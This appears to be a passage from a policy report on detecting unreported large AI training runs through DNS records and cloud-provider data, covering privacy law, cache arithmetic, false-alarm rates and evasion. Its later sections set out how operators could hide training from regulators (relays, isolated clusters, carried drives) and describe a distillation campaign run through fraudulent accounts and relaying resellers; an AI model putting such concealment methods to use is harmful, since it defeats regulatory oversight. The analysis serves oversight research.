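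QNAME minimisation, in which a resolver sends each server only the part of a name that it needs, hides full names from the upper levels of the DNS. A resolver that looks up etp.sandpool.org this way first queries a root server about "org", then queries a .org server about "sandpool.org", and sends the full name only to the pool's authoritative server. The .org operator therefore cannot tell whether a user wants the pool's mining server or its website. The full name still reaches the resolver and any sensor between it and the pool's server.

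Moura and colleagues dated this change at Google to December 2019, when the company's queries to .nl and .nz shifted sharply towards a type that resolvers use for shortened names. Google's engineers confirmed that they had switched the method on that month. Recent logs from top-level domains are therefore likely to be less specific than old ones.

The most complete gap in passive DNS coverage is private names, which a tenant can create to work only inside its own network, such as node-114.train.internal. Amazon's resolver answers lookups for these names without querying any outside server, so no public resolver, passive DNS company or authoritative operator receives them. Amazon can record the lookups its resolver answers, but many clusters run their own DNS for internal names, and Amazon's resolver does not receive those lookups.

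### Why the search leads back to the provider

Normally, only the cloud provider can connect a lookup with a tenant, and it also has the billing records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, rate record keeping by cloud providers as highly feasible because they already collect customer data for billing and for running their services. They also think providers could probably tell large training runs from other work and estimate the compute used without looking at the customer's code or data. DNS logs would add some detail about the software on the machines.

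An outsider can connect a lookup with a tenant only by luck, for example if the name identifies the company. Otherwise the outsider has at best a cloud address and a time, and must ask the provider which tenant was renting the address then. The time has to be exact because providers reassign addresses. DNSDB gives counts with first and last dates, which would not be precise enough even if it also identified senders. Whether the provider may name the tenant depends on the law.

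### When a lookup is personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. It does not protect companies as such. *Privacy Preserving Passive DNS* (Papadopoulos, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2020) summarises the law as treating internet addresses as personal data when someone can link the queries to the person who made them. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about visitors to German government websites, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that a visitor's changing address was personal data for the website's operator if the operator had legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help.

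Whether a record is personal data can therefore depend on who holds it. In 2025, in a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution authority, the court confirmed that coded data can be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. On this reasoning, a line in Amazon's log is personal data for Amazon if the account belongs to a freelance programmer, but may not be for a university that receives the line without the account and address. A DNSDB entry with only a name and an answer would usually fall outside the law, but a name such as annas-laptop.example.com might not.

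A cluster of 360 machines almost certainly belongs to a company, and most of its lookups come from software and reveal nothing about a person. But an investigator who searches a whole cloud for such a cluster also searches the records of students, freelancers and small firms. The GDPR permits the use of personal data for reasons such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest, but only as much data as the purpose requires. Handing over every tenant's lookups to find a few very large tenants would be hard to defend, because the provider could first identify those tenants from its billing records.

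The EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications also requires internet providers to erase or anonymise data about their customers' traffic once they no longer need it to deliver the service or send a bill. The directive protects companies as well as people. Member states can order providers to keep some data for longer, within limits that the Court of Justice has repeatedly tightened. Since August 2026, judges and prosecutors in one EU country have also been able to order service providers in another to produce data, but only in criminal cases. A missed notification is not by itself a crime under the AI Act, so they could not normally use these orders to investigate one.

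### What American law lets a provider disclose

Suppose the address belongs to Amazon and the investigator works for California's attorney general. The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to American authorities. There are exceptions, including when the customer consents, when the company needs to protect its own rights or property, and in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but none of these covers a suspicion that somebody has failed to publish a safety framework.

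The attorney general can instead compel disclosure, and the instrument decides how much the provider must hand over:

| Instrument | What it can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | The customer's name, contact details, times of use, assigned network addresses and means of payment | A statute authorises the subpoena, or a grand jury or court issues it |
| Court order | Other customer records, probably including DNS query logs | Specific facts suggest that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation |
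| Search warrant | All of these, and the contents of what the customer stores | A judge finds probable cause of a crime |

The second row includes the word "probably" because American courts have rarely had to decide whether a looked-up name is a mere record or part of a communication's contents. The third column shows a greater obstacle. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act punish breaches with civil penalties, so a breach of either law alone would not justify the court order or the warrant. A subpoena might still be enough, because an investigator who already has an address and an exact time mainly wants to know who was paying for the address. A subpoena can obtain that tenant's name, though query logs would be harder to get.

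American authorities can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they apply for an order. This would stop Google from deleting a temporary log that still existed, but a log from last week would already be gone. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends such orders to data that a provider under American jurisdiction stores abroad. This can conflict with Europe's GDPR, which restricts transfers based on a foreign order alone.

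The ban on volunteering records covers only disclosure to American federal, state and local authorities. The statute would not stop Amazon from giving a customer's query log to the European Commission, and it does not stop a provider from giving such records, as opposed to the contents of communications, to a private researcher. Other laws, such as the GDPR, or the provider's contract with the customer may still forbid such disclosures.

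Public resolvers make it harder to tell which country's law applies. About a quarter of the public resolver sites that Thiagarajan and Bustamante could locate were in a different country from the client, and Google accounted for roughly two-thirds of these cases. A query can also cross a border after it reaches the resolver. For example, a client in France may contact a resolver in France, but the query to the authoritative server leaves from Finland. The two researchers found similar cases that began in Colombia and ended in the United States, where the rules on surveillance and data retention are quite different.

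### What customers' contracts promise

In its standard customer agreement, Amazon promises not to disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. It also promises to tell the customer about such an order where the law allows. "Content" means what customers store and process on Amazon's machines, so the promise may not cover records that Amazon itself creates in running the service, such as a stream of DNS queries. Large AI companies usually negotiate their own contracts, which may well be stricter.

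The promise to notify is a problem for a secret inquiry, because a tenant who learns that a regulator has requested its records can delete its own logs and move the work. American courts can order a provider not to tell the tenant for a time, but a regulator that makes an informal request has no such protection.

Public resolvers make privacy promises to all their users. Cloudflare, for example, promises not to combine resolver data with other information to identify people, and not to share its resolver logs with any third party except APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, which may query anonymised data for research. A researcher looking for AI clusters would have to persuade Cloudflare to break its promise not to share logs, or persuade APNIC to treat the search as research on how the DNS works. DomainTools is more open because it sells the data, but it vets every customer and reserves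 the right to refuse anyone. It offers cheap or free access to some academics.

### Whether AI laws reach the records

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs from the developer of a general-purpose model. This presumably includes the developer's cloud invoices, and even DNS logs if the developer kept them. The Act contains no equivalent power to demand query logs from a cloud company that only rents out the machines. The Commission can therefore get the records once it knows which developer to suspect, but a DNS search is meant to identify that developer in the first place.

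An outside researcher with a credible DNS lead could still take it to the panel of independent scientists that the Act sets up. The panel can alert the Commission when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and it can ask the Commission to request information from the developer. The lead would have to point to a company and a model, not just to a block of cloud addresses.

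SB 53 and the RAISE Act likewise place their duties on developers, and neither gives the state a special right to a cloud provider's records. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and keep the IP addresses from which the customer managed the machines. It would not have required DNS queries. A legislature looking for large training runs would have little reason to require them, since it could require the customer's name and the amount of compute.

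Heim and colleagues propose legislation of roughly this kind. Regulators could request summary figures on compute use, while providers would keep detailed records confidential unless an enforcement or court case required them. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers and keep records for investigators. Query logs would count as detailed records.

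### Bulk collection and its alternatives

The objection to collecting DNS records in bulk is that together they form a profile of the people who made the lookups. *Assessing the Privacy Benefits of Domain Name Encryption* (2019) warns that passive collection over a long period can reveal users' online habits. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that people may not know that someone has placed a collector at their resolver. On a cloud, a start-up's lookups may also reveal which suppliers it is testing or which product it is about to launch. A database built to find a few training runs could also be used for other purposes.

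Defenders of passive DNS reply that collectors can remove the personal data. DNSDB, for example, merges identical answers, counts them and never records the client. This works well for research on domains but poorly for finding unreported training, because an investigator needs the client's address to connect a lookup with a tenant. That address is also what makes the data intrusive, so a collection with enough privacy protection to be sold widely is likely to be too anonymous for finding a cluster.

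Some proposals keep the user's address but restrict who can read it. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a prototype that stores passive DNS in a shared ledger with ten fields per record. All approved members can search fields such as the domain name and the answer, but only the organisation that owns the data can read the user's address. The system's administrators cannot read it. An investigator could search the open fields for a rare domain name and then ask the owner about a specific record. However, the prototype ran on only a handful of computers, and a cloud provider would have to join voluntarily.

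Hashing the names seems simpler but protects them only weakly, because domain names are easy to guess. A hash function turns each name into a code that nobody can directly reverse, so a provider could share codes instead of names, and a regulator could compare them with the codes of the names on its list. But there are only a few hundred million registered domains, and an ordinary computer can calculate millions of codes per second, so somebody could identify most registered names within minutes by hashing them and comparing the codes. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then whoever holds the key has to do the matching.

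With a narrow query, the provider searches its own records and returns only the result. A regulator might ask how many accounts had more than 300 machines with AI chips that all looked up the same two names within ten minutes. If the answer is four, the regulator learns how many accounts fit the pattern without seeing any tenant's records. It would then need legal grounds to learn who the four are. Someone independent would have to review the questions, because a regulator that asked twice with slightly different limits could compare the answers to single out one tenant.

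Narrow queries rely on the cloud providers' own answers, and the main providers have a conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models or have close partnerships with companies that do. Each would be searching for unreported runs by its partners and competitors, so it would have a reason to be lenient with its partners and a chance to learn about its competitors' work. A regulator would need some way to check the answers, such as setting up a few test accounts with known lookup patterns and seeing whether the provider's count included them.

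## From matching lookups to a list of suspects: cluster size and false alarms

An investigator with DNS records still has to decide which tenants to examine more closely. The number of lookups is a poor guide to the size of a tenant's cluster, because caches and software settings can change the count more than the number of machines does. Unreported runs are also probably so rare that even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly innocent tenants.

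### At most 288 queries a day

With a TTL of 300 seconds, the number of queries that a cache sends upstream for one name in a day cannot exceed

86,400 / 300 = 288.

Suppose a machine with eight chips looks up the name once a minute. It makes 1,440 lookups a day, and its cache passes on 288 of them. A cluster of 29,000 chips, enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, has 3,625 such machines. Together they make 5.2 million lookups a day, but if they share one cache, it still passes on only 288. In practice, the total can be higher. Software often requests a name's address in both the older and the newer format, which doubles the limit to 576, and a few extra queries can get through while the cache waits for an answer.

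In *Modeling TTL-based Internet Caches*, Jung, Berger and Balakrishnan give a general rule that a cache passes on 1/(n + 1) of lookups if it answers an average of n more before each stored answer expires. For the large cluster above, that is one lookup in 18,125. The rule closely matched traffic recorded at MIT and a Korean research institute in 2000 and 2001. It assumes that the gaps between lookups are independent. Real lookups tend to come in bunches, and machines that start a job together are an extreme case. This bunching should let the cache answer even more of the lookups.

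Below the limit, an investigator can try to work backwards. *Towards Plugging Privacy Leaks in Domain Name System* (2009) gives a formula for estimating the original number of lookups from the upstream count, k. For one day and a TTL of 300 seconds, it becomes

k / (1 - k/288).

| Upstream queries in a day | Estimated lookups |
|---|---|
| 144 | 288 |
| 280 | 10,080 |
| 286 | 41,184 |
| 287 | 82,656 |
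| 288 | No finite estimate |

The estimate is useless near the limit, because it falls by half if the sensor misses one query out of 287. The formula also assumes that lookups arrive at random, but software often makes them on a timer. The single machine above would produce 288 upstream queries, for which the formula gives an infinite estimate.

Even an exact count of lookups would not give the number of machines. A total of 82,656 lookups a day could come from about 57 machines that each look up a name every minute, or from 3,444 machines that each look it up every hour.

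The operator of a name's authoritative server could make the count more informative. *Modeling and Predicting DNS Server Load* (2016) notes that this operator sets the TTL and can measure how often each resolver sends a query. Cutting the TTL from 300 seconds to 10 would raise the limit to 8,640 queries a day for each cache that respects the new value. But the operator can do this only for its own names and future lookups.

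### When the count rises with the number of machines

Counts are most useful when the sensor is below the cache and the records identify each machine. The investigator can then count distinct machines instead of lookups, so a cache that suppresses repeat lookups has little effect on the count.

The upstream count can also rise if the cluster has many separate caches. Many tenants manage their clusters with Kubernetes, a program that distributes work among machines and provides DNS servers for them. AWS's *Scale CoreDNS Pods for high DNS traffic* explains that a new Kubernetes cluster on AWS gets two of these servers by default, however many machines it has. Customers can turn on automatic scaling, which provides one server for every 16 machines or every 256 processor cores, whichever gives more servers.

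Another option puts a cache on every machine. Kubernetes' *KEP-1024*, the design proposal for this feature, gives the example of a cluster with ten machines and three DNS servers. The feature raises the number of machines that look up outside names from three, the ones running the servers, to all ten. Each cache can hold 10,000 answers by default, according to Kubernetes, so a training job is unlikely to fill it and push answers out early.

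The table shows how much these choices matter, assuming 192 processor cores per machine and caches that keep each answer for the full 300 seconds.

| Cluster | DNS setting | Caches | Maximum queries leaving the cluster per name per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 machines | AWS default | 2 | 576 |
| 360 machines | AWS default | 2 | 576 |
| 360 machines | Automatic scaling, no upper limit | 270 | 77,760 |
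| 360 machines | One cache per machine | 360 | 103,680 |
| 8 machines | One cache per machine | 8 | 2,304 |

The eight-machine cluster in the last row can send four times as many queries as the 3,600-machine cluster in the first row. The choice of cloud alone may explain the difference, because Google Cloud's *Set up NodeLocal DNSCache* describes a type of Kubernetes cluster that has a cache on every machine by default. An outside sensor would usually record fewer queries than the table shows, because the provider's resolver also caches answers.

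A third opportunity comes when a job starts. *Under the hood* (Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi) describes an Amazon test in which 100,000 machines joined one cluster in 50 minutes, about 2,000 a minute. If each machine had looked up the same name once, a sensor below the caches could have recorded 100,000 lookups, while a single shared cache with a TTL of 300 seconds would have forwarded about ten. At the same rate, 360 machines would join in 11 seconds, so the shared cache would forward one query, the same as for a single machine.

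Bursts also have innocent causes. In the same test, Amazon's software moved all 100,000 machines to a new system image in about four hours and replaced 1,000 faulty machines in under five minutes. A company that only runs finished models does this kind of maintenance too.

### Settings that change the count

Some settings multiply lookups without any change in the hardware. In the sample configuration in Kubernetes' *DNS for Services and Pods*, programs first treat any name with fewer than five dots as a possible internal name. AWS's *Cluster Services* shows that a program looking up api.example.com then tries up to four internal versions before the real name, making up to five lookups in total. AWS recommends lowering the threshold to two dots, which removes the extra lookups. A record made inside the cluster would include these extra lookups, but an outside sensor would miss them.

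Faults can have a much larger effect. In *Excessive dns queries*, lhuang (2020) told the support desk for Slurm, another cluster job scheduler, that one cluster's controllers were making up to 32 million DNS queries a day, or about 370 a second. A second Slurm cluster at the same site did not have the problem.

A setting can also remove lookups altogether. By default, Hugging Face's download tool contacts the company's site to check for a newer version even if the machine already has the latest file. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes an offline setting that stops these requests, so the tool has no reason to look up the site's name. Engineers may turn it on just because their network is slow.

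Even the number of machines that send queries can depend on software. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes how the company changed its scheduling rules to pack work onto fewer machines. Some machines ended up with ten or more copies of the DNS server and exceeded Azure's limit of about 200 outside lookups a second. OpenAI then configured the scheduler to spread the copies out again. An investigator who measured size by counting addresses, as Adeniran and Mohaisen did for mining pools, might have concluded that the cluster had shrunk and then grown.

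### Three hidden runs and 400 false alarms

A test could avoid raw counts and combine names, timing and the number of distinct machines instead. It would still have to find a few hidden runs among thousands of lawful tenants. The following calculation uses assumed inputs, because nobody has measured any of them:

- 20,000 tenants rent AI chips on the clouds being searched.
- Five of them hide a reportable run.
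- The test flags 60% of hidden runs.
- It wrongly flags 2% of the other tenants.

The test then gives

5 x 0.60 = 3 correct alarms

19,995 x 0.02 = 400 false alarms.

The test is 30 times as likely to flag a tenant with a hidden run as one without, but fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct because there are about 4,000 innocent tenants for every hidden run. The result also depends heavily on the guess that there are five hidden runs. With 50, the test would give 30 correct alarms, still far fewer than the 399 false ones.

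At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the same search would give three correct alarms and two false ones. An authority could easily investigate five tenants, so the case for a DNS search of the whole cloud depends on whether such a low rate is realistic.

### Why 0.01% is not a safe assumption

Perdisci and colleagues used the 0.01% ceiling when they evaluated IoTFinder's fingerprints of household devices. They tested for false matches on computers, phones and tablets at a university, few of which would contact a thermostat maker's servers every hour.

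The household devices that IoTFinder could not tell apart are a better guide to AI tenants than its campus false-positive rate. For example, a Belkin hub's fingerprint matched a Belkin motion sensor and a Belkin switch with an average score of 1.0, so no threshold could separate them. The campus rate missed such errors because the comparison group contained no household devices. Tenants who use the same package site, model library and logging service are more like these three products than like a thermostat and a laptop.

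A stricter threshold also misses more. When the false-positive ceiling was lowered from 0.1% to 0.01%, IoTFinder missed four of the 50 devices it had found separately and ten of the 40 it had found in mixed traffic. The calculation above used a 60% detection rate for both false-positive rates, which is probably too high for the stricter one. If the detection rate fell by a quarter, as in the mixed test, the search would find about two hidden runs instead of three.

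It would also be hard to prove that a test for tenants had reached a false alarm rate of 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, an analyst would need to test about 30,000 independent innocent tenants without a false alarm. The example has fewer than 20,000, and many of them would use the same software, so one update to a popular package could trigger hundreds of false alarms on the same day.

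The false-alarm rate also needs a time period. Perdisci and colleagues compared fingerprints with one day of traffic at a time. If a search with a daily rate of 0.01% ran every day for 100 days and each day's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 1% of tenants, or roughly 200, at least once. The same tenants would probably trigger repeated alarms, so the total would be lower, but it could still be far above the two expected from a single day.

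### Starting with the 200 largest renters

A reportable run needs thousands of chips, so rental records can exclude most tenants before anyone looks at DNS data. Suppose that the analyst keeps only the 200 tenants who rent the most chips, and that all five hidden runs are among them. With the original rates, the test gives

5 x 0.60 = 3 correct alarms

195 x 0.02 = about 4 false alarms.

The improvement comes from the rental records, which ruled out 19,800 innocent tenants without excluding any of the five hidden runs. The DNS test then ruled out about 191 more innocent tenants but missed two of the hidden runs.

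The value of the DNS test is therefore how much it improves on a search that uses rental records alone, which depends on how many tenants the authority can investigate. An authority that can question all 200 would find more hidden runs by doing so than by following up only the DNS alarms. If it can question only ten, following up the seven alarms would find three hidden runs, whereas questioning ten tenants at random would find an average of 0.25. The fairest comparison is with questioning the ten largest renters, or the top ten in whatever other ranking the rental records allow.

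The 2% false-alarm rate is also harder to defend for this smaller group, because large renters are the tenants most likely to train large models lawfully. A reported run and an unreported one can produce the same lookups. Suppose 40 of the 195 innocent tenants are training lawfully on a similar scale, and the test flags 60% of them, the same share as for hidden runs. Those 40 tenants would produce 24 false alarms, and the other 155 would produce about three at the 2% rate.

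| Tenants searched | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 2% | 3 | 400 | 0.7% |
| All 20,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 200 largest | 2% | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 200 largest, 40 with similar lawful runs | 60% for those 40, 2% for the rest | 3 | 27 | 10% |

The authority could remove some of the 27 by checking which companies have already notified it. This check would not remove runs just below the threshold or research runs that the law doesn't cover.

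### Testing the method before using it

A careful analyst would first run training jobs of known size on rented machines, some sharing a DNS cache and others each with their own. The test should also include innocent jobs that look similar, such as a large inference service restarting all its machines or a lawful training run just below the threshold. Someone other than the test's designer should set up some of the jobs. When an outside group gave Perdisci and colleagues traffic from six household devices, IoTFinder recognised five but consistently missed an Apple TV, whose score never rose above 0.54, short of the 0.76 needed for a detection.

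Testing on a small number of jobs also leaves the detection rate uncertain. If the test flags 30 of 50 hidden-run jobs, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. Real investigations would not narrow this range much, because they rarely reveal what the test missed. In the example with 200 tenants, 193 receive no alarm, and two of those hide a run. Checking 20 of the 193 at random would find only 0.2 hidden runs on average.

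The analyst has to measure the false-positive rate on real tenants who agree to take part and whose work can be confirmed. Perdisci and colleagues trained their fingerprints on two weeks of traffic and tested them on the next two, but with the same devices. For AI tenants, the analyst should keep whole companies out of the design stage and use them only for the final test. Otherwise the method may be fitted to one company's software and appear more accurate than it is. The held-out group should be mainly large renters, since those are the tenants the analyst will be examining. Even if none of 150 such renters set off a false alarm, that would show only that the rate is probably below 2%.

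Before examining any suspects, the analyst should fix an alarm budget, the largest number of alarms the authority can investigate properly in a given period. Suppose the budget is ten per quarter and three alarms are correct. The quarterly false-positive rate could then be at most 0.035% in a search of all 20,000 tenants, or 3.6% in a search of the 200 largest. The analyst sets the threshold to stay within the budget, preferably with a margin, as IoTFinder did, because false alarms may become more common on new data. The budget is a maximum, so a quarter with no convincing matches should produce no suspects.

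The authority also needs a written rule for what it may do after an alarm. A reasonable rule would let it check whether the company has already reported the run and, where the law permits, ask the provider to preserve the relevant records and confirm the scale of the rental. The authority should question the company only if that evidence also points to a reportable run. An alarm alone should not justify publishing the company's name, suspending its account or reading its data. If the rental records show an innocent explanation, the authority should close the case and delete the tenant's DNS records. It also should not clear a company just because there was no alarm, since the test in the example misses two out of five hidden runs.

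## How operators could avoid detection, and what hiding costs them

The 60% detection rate assumed earlier does not account for tenants who learn how the test works and change their behaviour. There seems to be no published study of AI developers hiding from a DNS search, so the nearest evidence comes from cryptocurrency mining. Criminals who mine on other people's machines have had years to learn how to avoid being caught by lists of mining pool names.

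### Mining pools that do not advertise

A stealthy mining pool accepts miners but does not publish its address. Some work directly on a cryptocurrency's blockchain. Others are relays, which collect results from many miners and pass them to a larger pool as if they came from one customer. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) found 7,629 stealthy pool services in 59 countries in *Under the Dark*. The services ran on only 2,113 addresses, so there are probably far fewer operators than services.

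From May to October 2022, the researchers looked for mining pools by starting from destinations in an internet provider's traffic records rather than from domain names. They sent each destination a login request in three common versions of the mining protocol, with and without encryption. They counted a server as a pool if it replied in the protocol's format, even with an error message. In November they repeated the test across the entire IPv4 address space, using the 32 most popular mining ports.

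The researchers turned to passive DNS only after this, and it gave them 17,488 names that had pointed to the stealthy pools. They used the names to look for websites advertising a pool, and removed the pools that had one. Only 654 of the 5,600 web addresses they tried returned a page, so the count may still include some public pools with dead websites.

The results show how little a list of names would have caught:

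| | Public pools | Stealthy pools |
|---|---|---|
| Names containing a mining word, such as "pool" or "btc" | 93.0% | 5.9% |
| Names that security tools flagged | 91.6% | 4.6% |
| Addresses that security tools flagged | 82.5% | 23.3% |
| Time that names stayed in use | Over a year for more than half | Under ten days for nearly half |

A third of the stealthy names appeared in the DNS records for less than a day, so even a good list would soon be out of date. Adeniran and Mohaisen took the names they searched for from a public website, and their search would have missed almost all of these pools.

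Many of the stealthy pools served criminals. Zhang and colleagues grouped the malicious ones into 439 campaigns, some of which belonged to known criminal groups. The researchers also registered nine expired pool names, for a total of $4.54. In December 2022, mining software on the machines of 1,796 victims in 44 countries was still trying to log in to six of these abandoned pools.

### Aliases and relays

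An alias is a DNS record that makes one name stand for another. A filter that compares lookups with a list of mining pools will miss software that contains only an alias for a pool. Passive DNS can reveal the pool, because it records the answer to the lookup, which includes the pool's real name.

*A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) used current and historical DNS answers to find 215 aliases in mining malware. Shared aliases helped connect the samples of the most profitable campaign, which had earned about $20 million.

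A relay hides more than an alias does. The miners look up only the relay's name, and the pool receives all their work from one machine. Criminals use relays partly because a pool may ban an account that has more than about 100 machines.

The pool remains a weak point for miners who connect to it directly. After Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the $20 million campaign to the largest pools, two of its accounts lost access in October 2018. A pool operator told the researchers the accounts had connected from 5,352 and 8,099 different IP addresses. The criminals moved to another pool, but their income fell considerably, partly because the mining algorithm also changed that month.

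Criminals have since relied less on aliases. Among the campaigns that Zhang and colleagues identified, the share using an alias for a public pool fell from 11.9% in 2019 to 2.1% in 2022. By 2022, 98.2% had names pointing to their own servers.

### Finding a pool by its protocol

*CryptoCatch* describes a detection system that needs no list of names. A classifier first examines the size and timing of encrypted packets. More than half of the mining packets in the researchers' data were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with fewer than 10% of ordinary packets. The system then probes each suspected server by posing as a miner, much as Veselý and Žádník did for their catalogue.

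This probe worked on 147 of 149 pool addresses, although the researchers had set up all nine of the private pools and most of the relays themselves. It failed on two pools for mining in web browsers, which ignored requests without a registered key.

The researchers also tested the whole system on six hours of campus traffic, which contained 150 mining connections and 27,924 others. At its more sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of the 150 but also flagged 3.85% of the others, or about 1,075, so only 11% of its alarms were correct. The probes then removed every false alarm without losing any of the 132 mining connections.

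A miner can easily change a pool's name but still has to exchange work with a pool or relay, so defenders can look for that exchange instead of the name. This doesn't always work, because a pool can refuse unknown clients and a private tunnel can disguise the traffic. *CryptoCatch* also leaves out miners who work alone, on the grounds that they rarely make a profit.

### Does a trainer need an outside party?

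The lesson would not apply to AI training if an operator did not depend on any particular outside party, its machines did not need public DNS names during the run, and working this way had few drawbacks.

Most training has no equivalent of a cryptocurrency mining pool, so investigators have no outside server to probe. A tenant does need the cloud provider's services, but DNS lookups for them can stay inside the provider's network.

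The clearest exception is a developer who trains a model on the output of another company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A developer can collect most such material in advance and store it. But Anthropic also found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. If Claude graded the answers while the model was training, the run depended on repeated contact with an outside company.

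Even then, DNS records would have been poor evidence, because many ordinary businesses use Claude and the three companies reached it through resellers that acted as relays. Anthropic identified them from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic competes with all three and published only a summary of its evidence. Still, as in mining, the outside party had far better records than any DNS sensor would have.

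### Running without public names

Some shared research clusters already keep their computing machines off the internet. According to MIT SuperCloud's *Using the Download Partition*, users have to download software and data through separate machines. The University of Edinburgh's *Cluster networking* advises users to fetch data before a job starts, because downloads run on the computing machines often fail.

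Production clusters can also keep a training run's largest data flows internal. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster with 504 AI chips, about a sixth of what a 100-day run at the EU threshold would need under the earlier assumption. Its machines load training data and save checkpoints over a dedicated storage network. None of that traffic needs a public DNS name, though the machines could still look up names for other purposes.

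Machines that do have outside access reach the internet in different ways. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training language models across three supercomputers. Machines at Snellius in the Netherlands could connect directly to the internet, those at LUMI in Finland shared a public address, and those at Frontier in the United States had to go through a web relay. A relay like Frontier's normally looks up outside names itself, so DNS records would contain the relay's address, not the addresses of the training machines.

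Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about network surveillance in general. They describe a training cluster's outside traffic as modest and intermittent, and expect that a determined operator could eliminate it as a signal. They base this on how training works and did not measure any cluster, but the research clusters suggest that running a cluster without public DNS names is practical.

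### Updates, staff and data

Isolation makes some work slower. If engineers find a fault mid-run and need a package that nobody copied in advance, someone has to fetch it on another machine, check it and bring it in. This could be a serious nuisance for a team whose code changes every day, but a team that has already tested its software on a smaller cluster may need only a few changes.

The operator's staff also have to start the job, watch it and replace faulty machines. The provider can record their connections if they work remotely, and the data centre's staff will know about them if they work on site.

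Moving data physically can take a lot of effort. Huang and Lin (2025) report in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data for about 300 rented servers. If each server had eight chips, the cluster had about 2,400 chips, slightly fewer than a 100-day run at the EU threshold would need.

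The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and training program, because they knew major changes would be difficult once the data had left China. They later returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

The company flew the drives mainly for speed, since it expected an internet transfer to take months. Sending 80 terabytes would take 74 days at 100 megabits per second, or about 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second. Either transfer could begin with a single DNS lookup, so flying the drives would have kept almost nothing out of the DNS records.

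They did create other evidence. The company had registered a Malaysian entity with three local directors, rented servers from a data centre and sent staff through customs. Huang and Lin based their report on accounts from people involved and a corporate registry document. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) then reported that the Malaysian government was looking into the matter. The suspected evasion concerned American export controls, not a duty to report training, but moving data this way would take similar expense and effort in either case.

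### What each kind of hiding costs

The table lists the main ways a trainer could reduce its DNS traces, and what each would leave for others to find.

| Kind of concealment | Main cost | What remains visible, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar names or aliases | A few dollars and some upkeep | The lookups, to the resolver and any sensor above it |
| An outside resolver or encrypted DNS | Very little | The names, to the resolver's operator; other traffic, to the cloud provider |
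| A relay | An extra machine that can fail or slow transfers | Connections to the relay, to the cloud provider; the relay's lookups, to its own resolver |
| Local copies of software and data | Storage and preparation time | The original downloads, to the sites that supplied them; the stored volume, to the cloud provider |
| No outside connection | Slower repairs and less convenient access | The rented machines and their power use, to the cloud provider |
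| Data carried on drives | Travel and weeks of preparation | Deliveries and visitors, to the data centre |

Miners can also hide from name lists cheaply, since a new domain name costs less than a dollar and relay software is free. But a miner still has to exchange work with a pool, while an AI trainer who keeps everything local has no such exchange to hide.

Local copies may even save a trainer money by speeding up restarts, as at ByteDance. Hiding from physical measurements is much more expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the best disguise against a power meter required 93 to 267% more compute in small-scale tests.

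Hiding takes little effort when a run uses one large cluster. Splitting the run over many small sites adds connections and involves more people. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 16-chip sites would need about 130 hosts.

### Why a lack of lookups is not suspicious

Companies have good reasons to isolate a training cluster, such as protecting a valuable model from theft, keeping customers' data private and preventing a failed download from stopping thousands of chips. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) makes the security case for air-gapped AI systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An investigator who looks for large tenants that make almost no outside lookups could therefore flag companies that isolated their clusters for these reasons.

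The earlier example of 200 large tenants, five of them with hidden runs, shows how little an absence of lookups would add. Suppose that all five hidden clusters make no outside lookups, and neither do 60% of the other 195 tenants. The investigator would then have 122 suspects:

5 + (195 x 0.60) = 122

If 60% of innocent tenants also fit the pattern, only 4.1% of the tenants that fit it would have a hidden run, compared with 2.5% of all 200. The 60% is a guess, but even at 20%, the investigator would have 39 innocent tenants and five guilty ones.

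Treating a lack of outside traffic as suspicious would also be hard to combine with Seferis and Fist's proposal to treat outside traffic from a training job as a warning sign, because every large trainer would then be a suspect.

### When the provider controls the records

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish between a tenant who hides training from a cloud provider and an operator who hides it from a regulator. The tenant controls only the programs on the rented machines, while an operator with its own data centre also controls the hardware and the software that manages it. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that monitoring such an operator requires chips that prevent it from switching off or falsifying the measurements.

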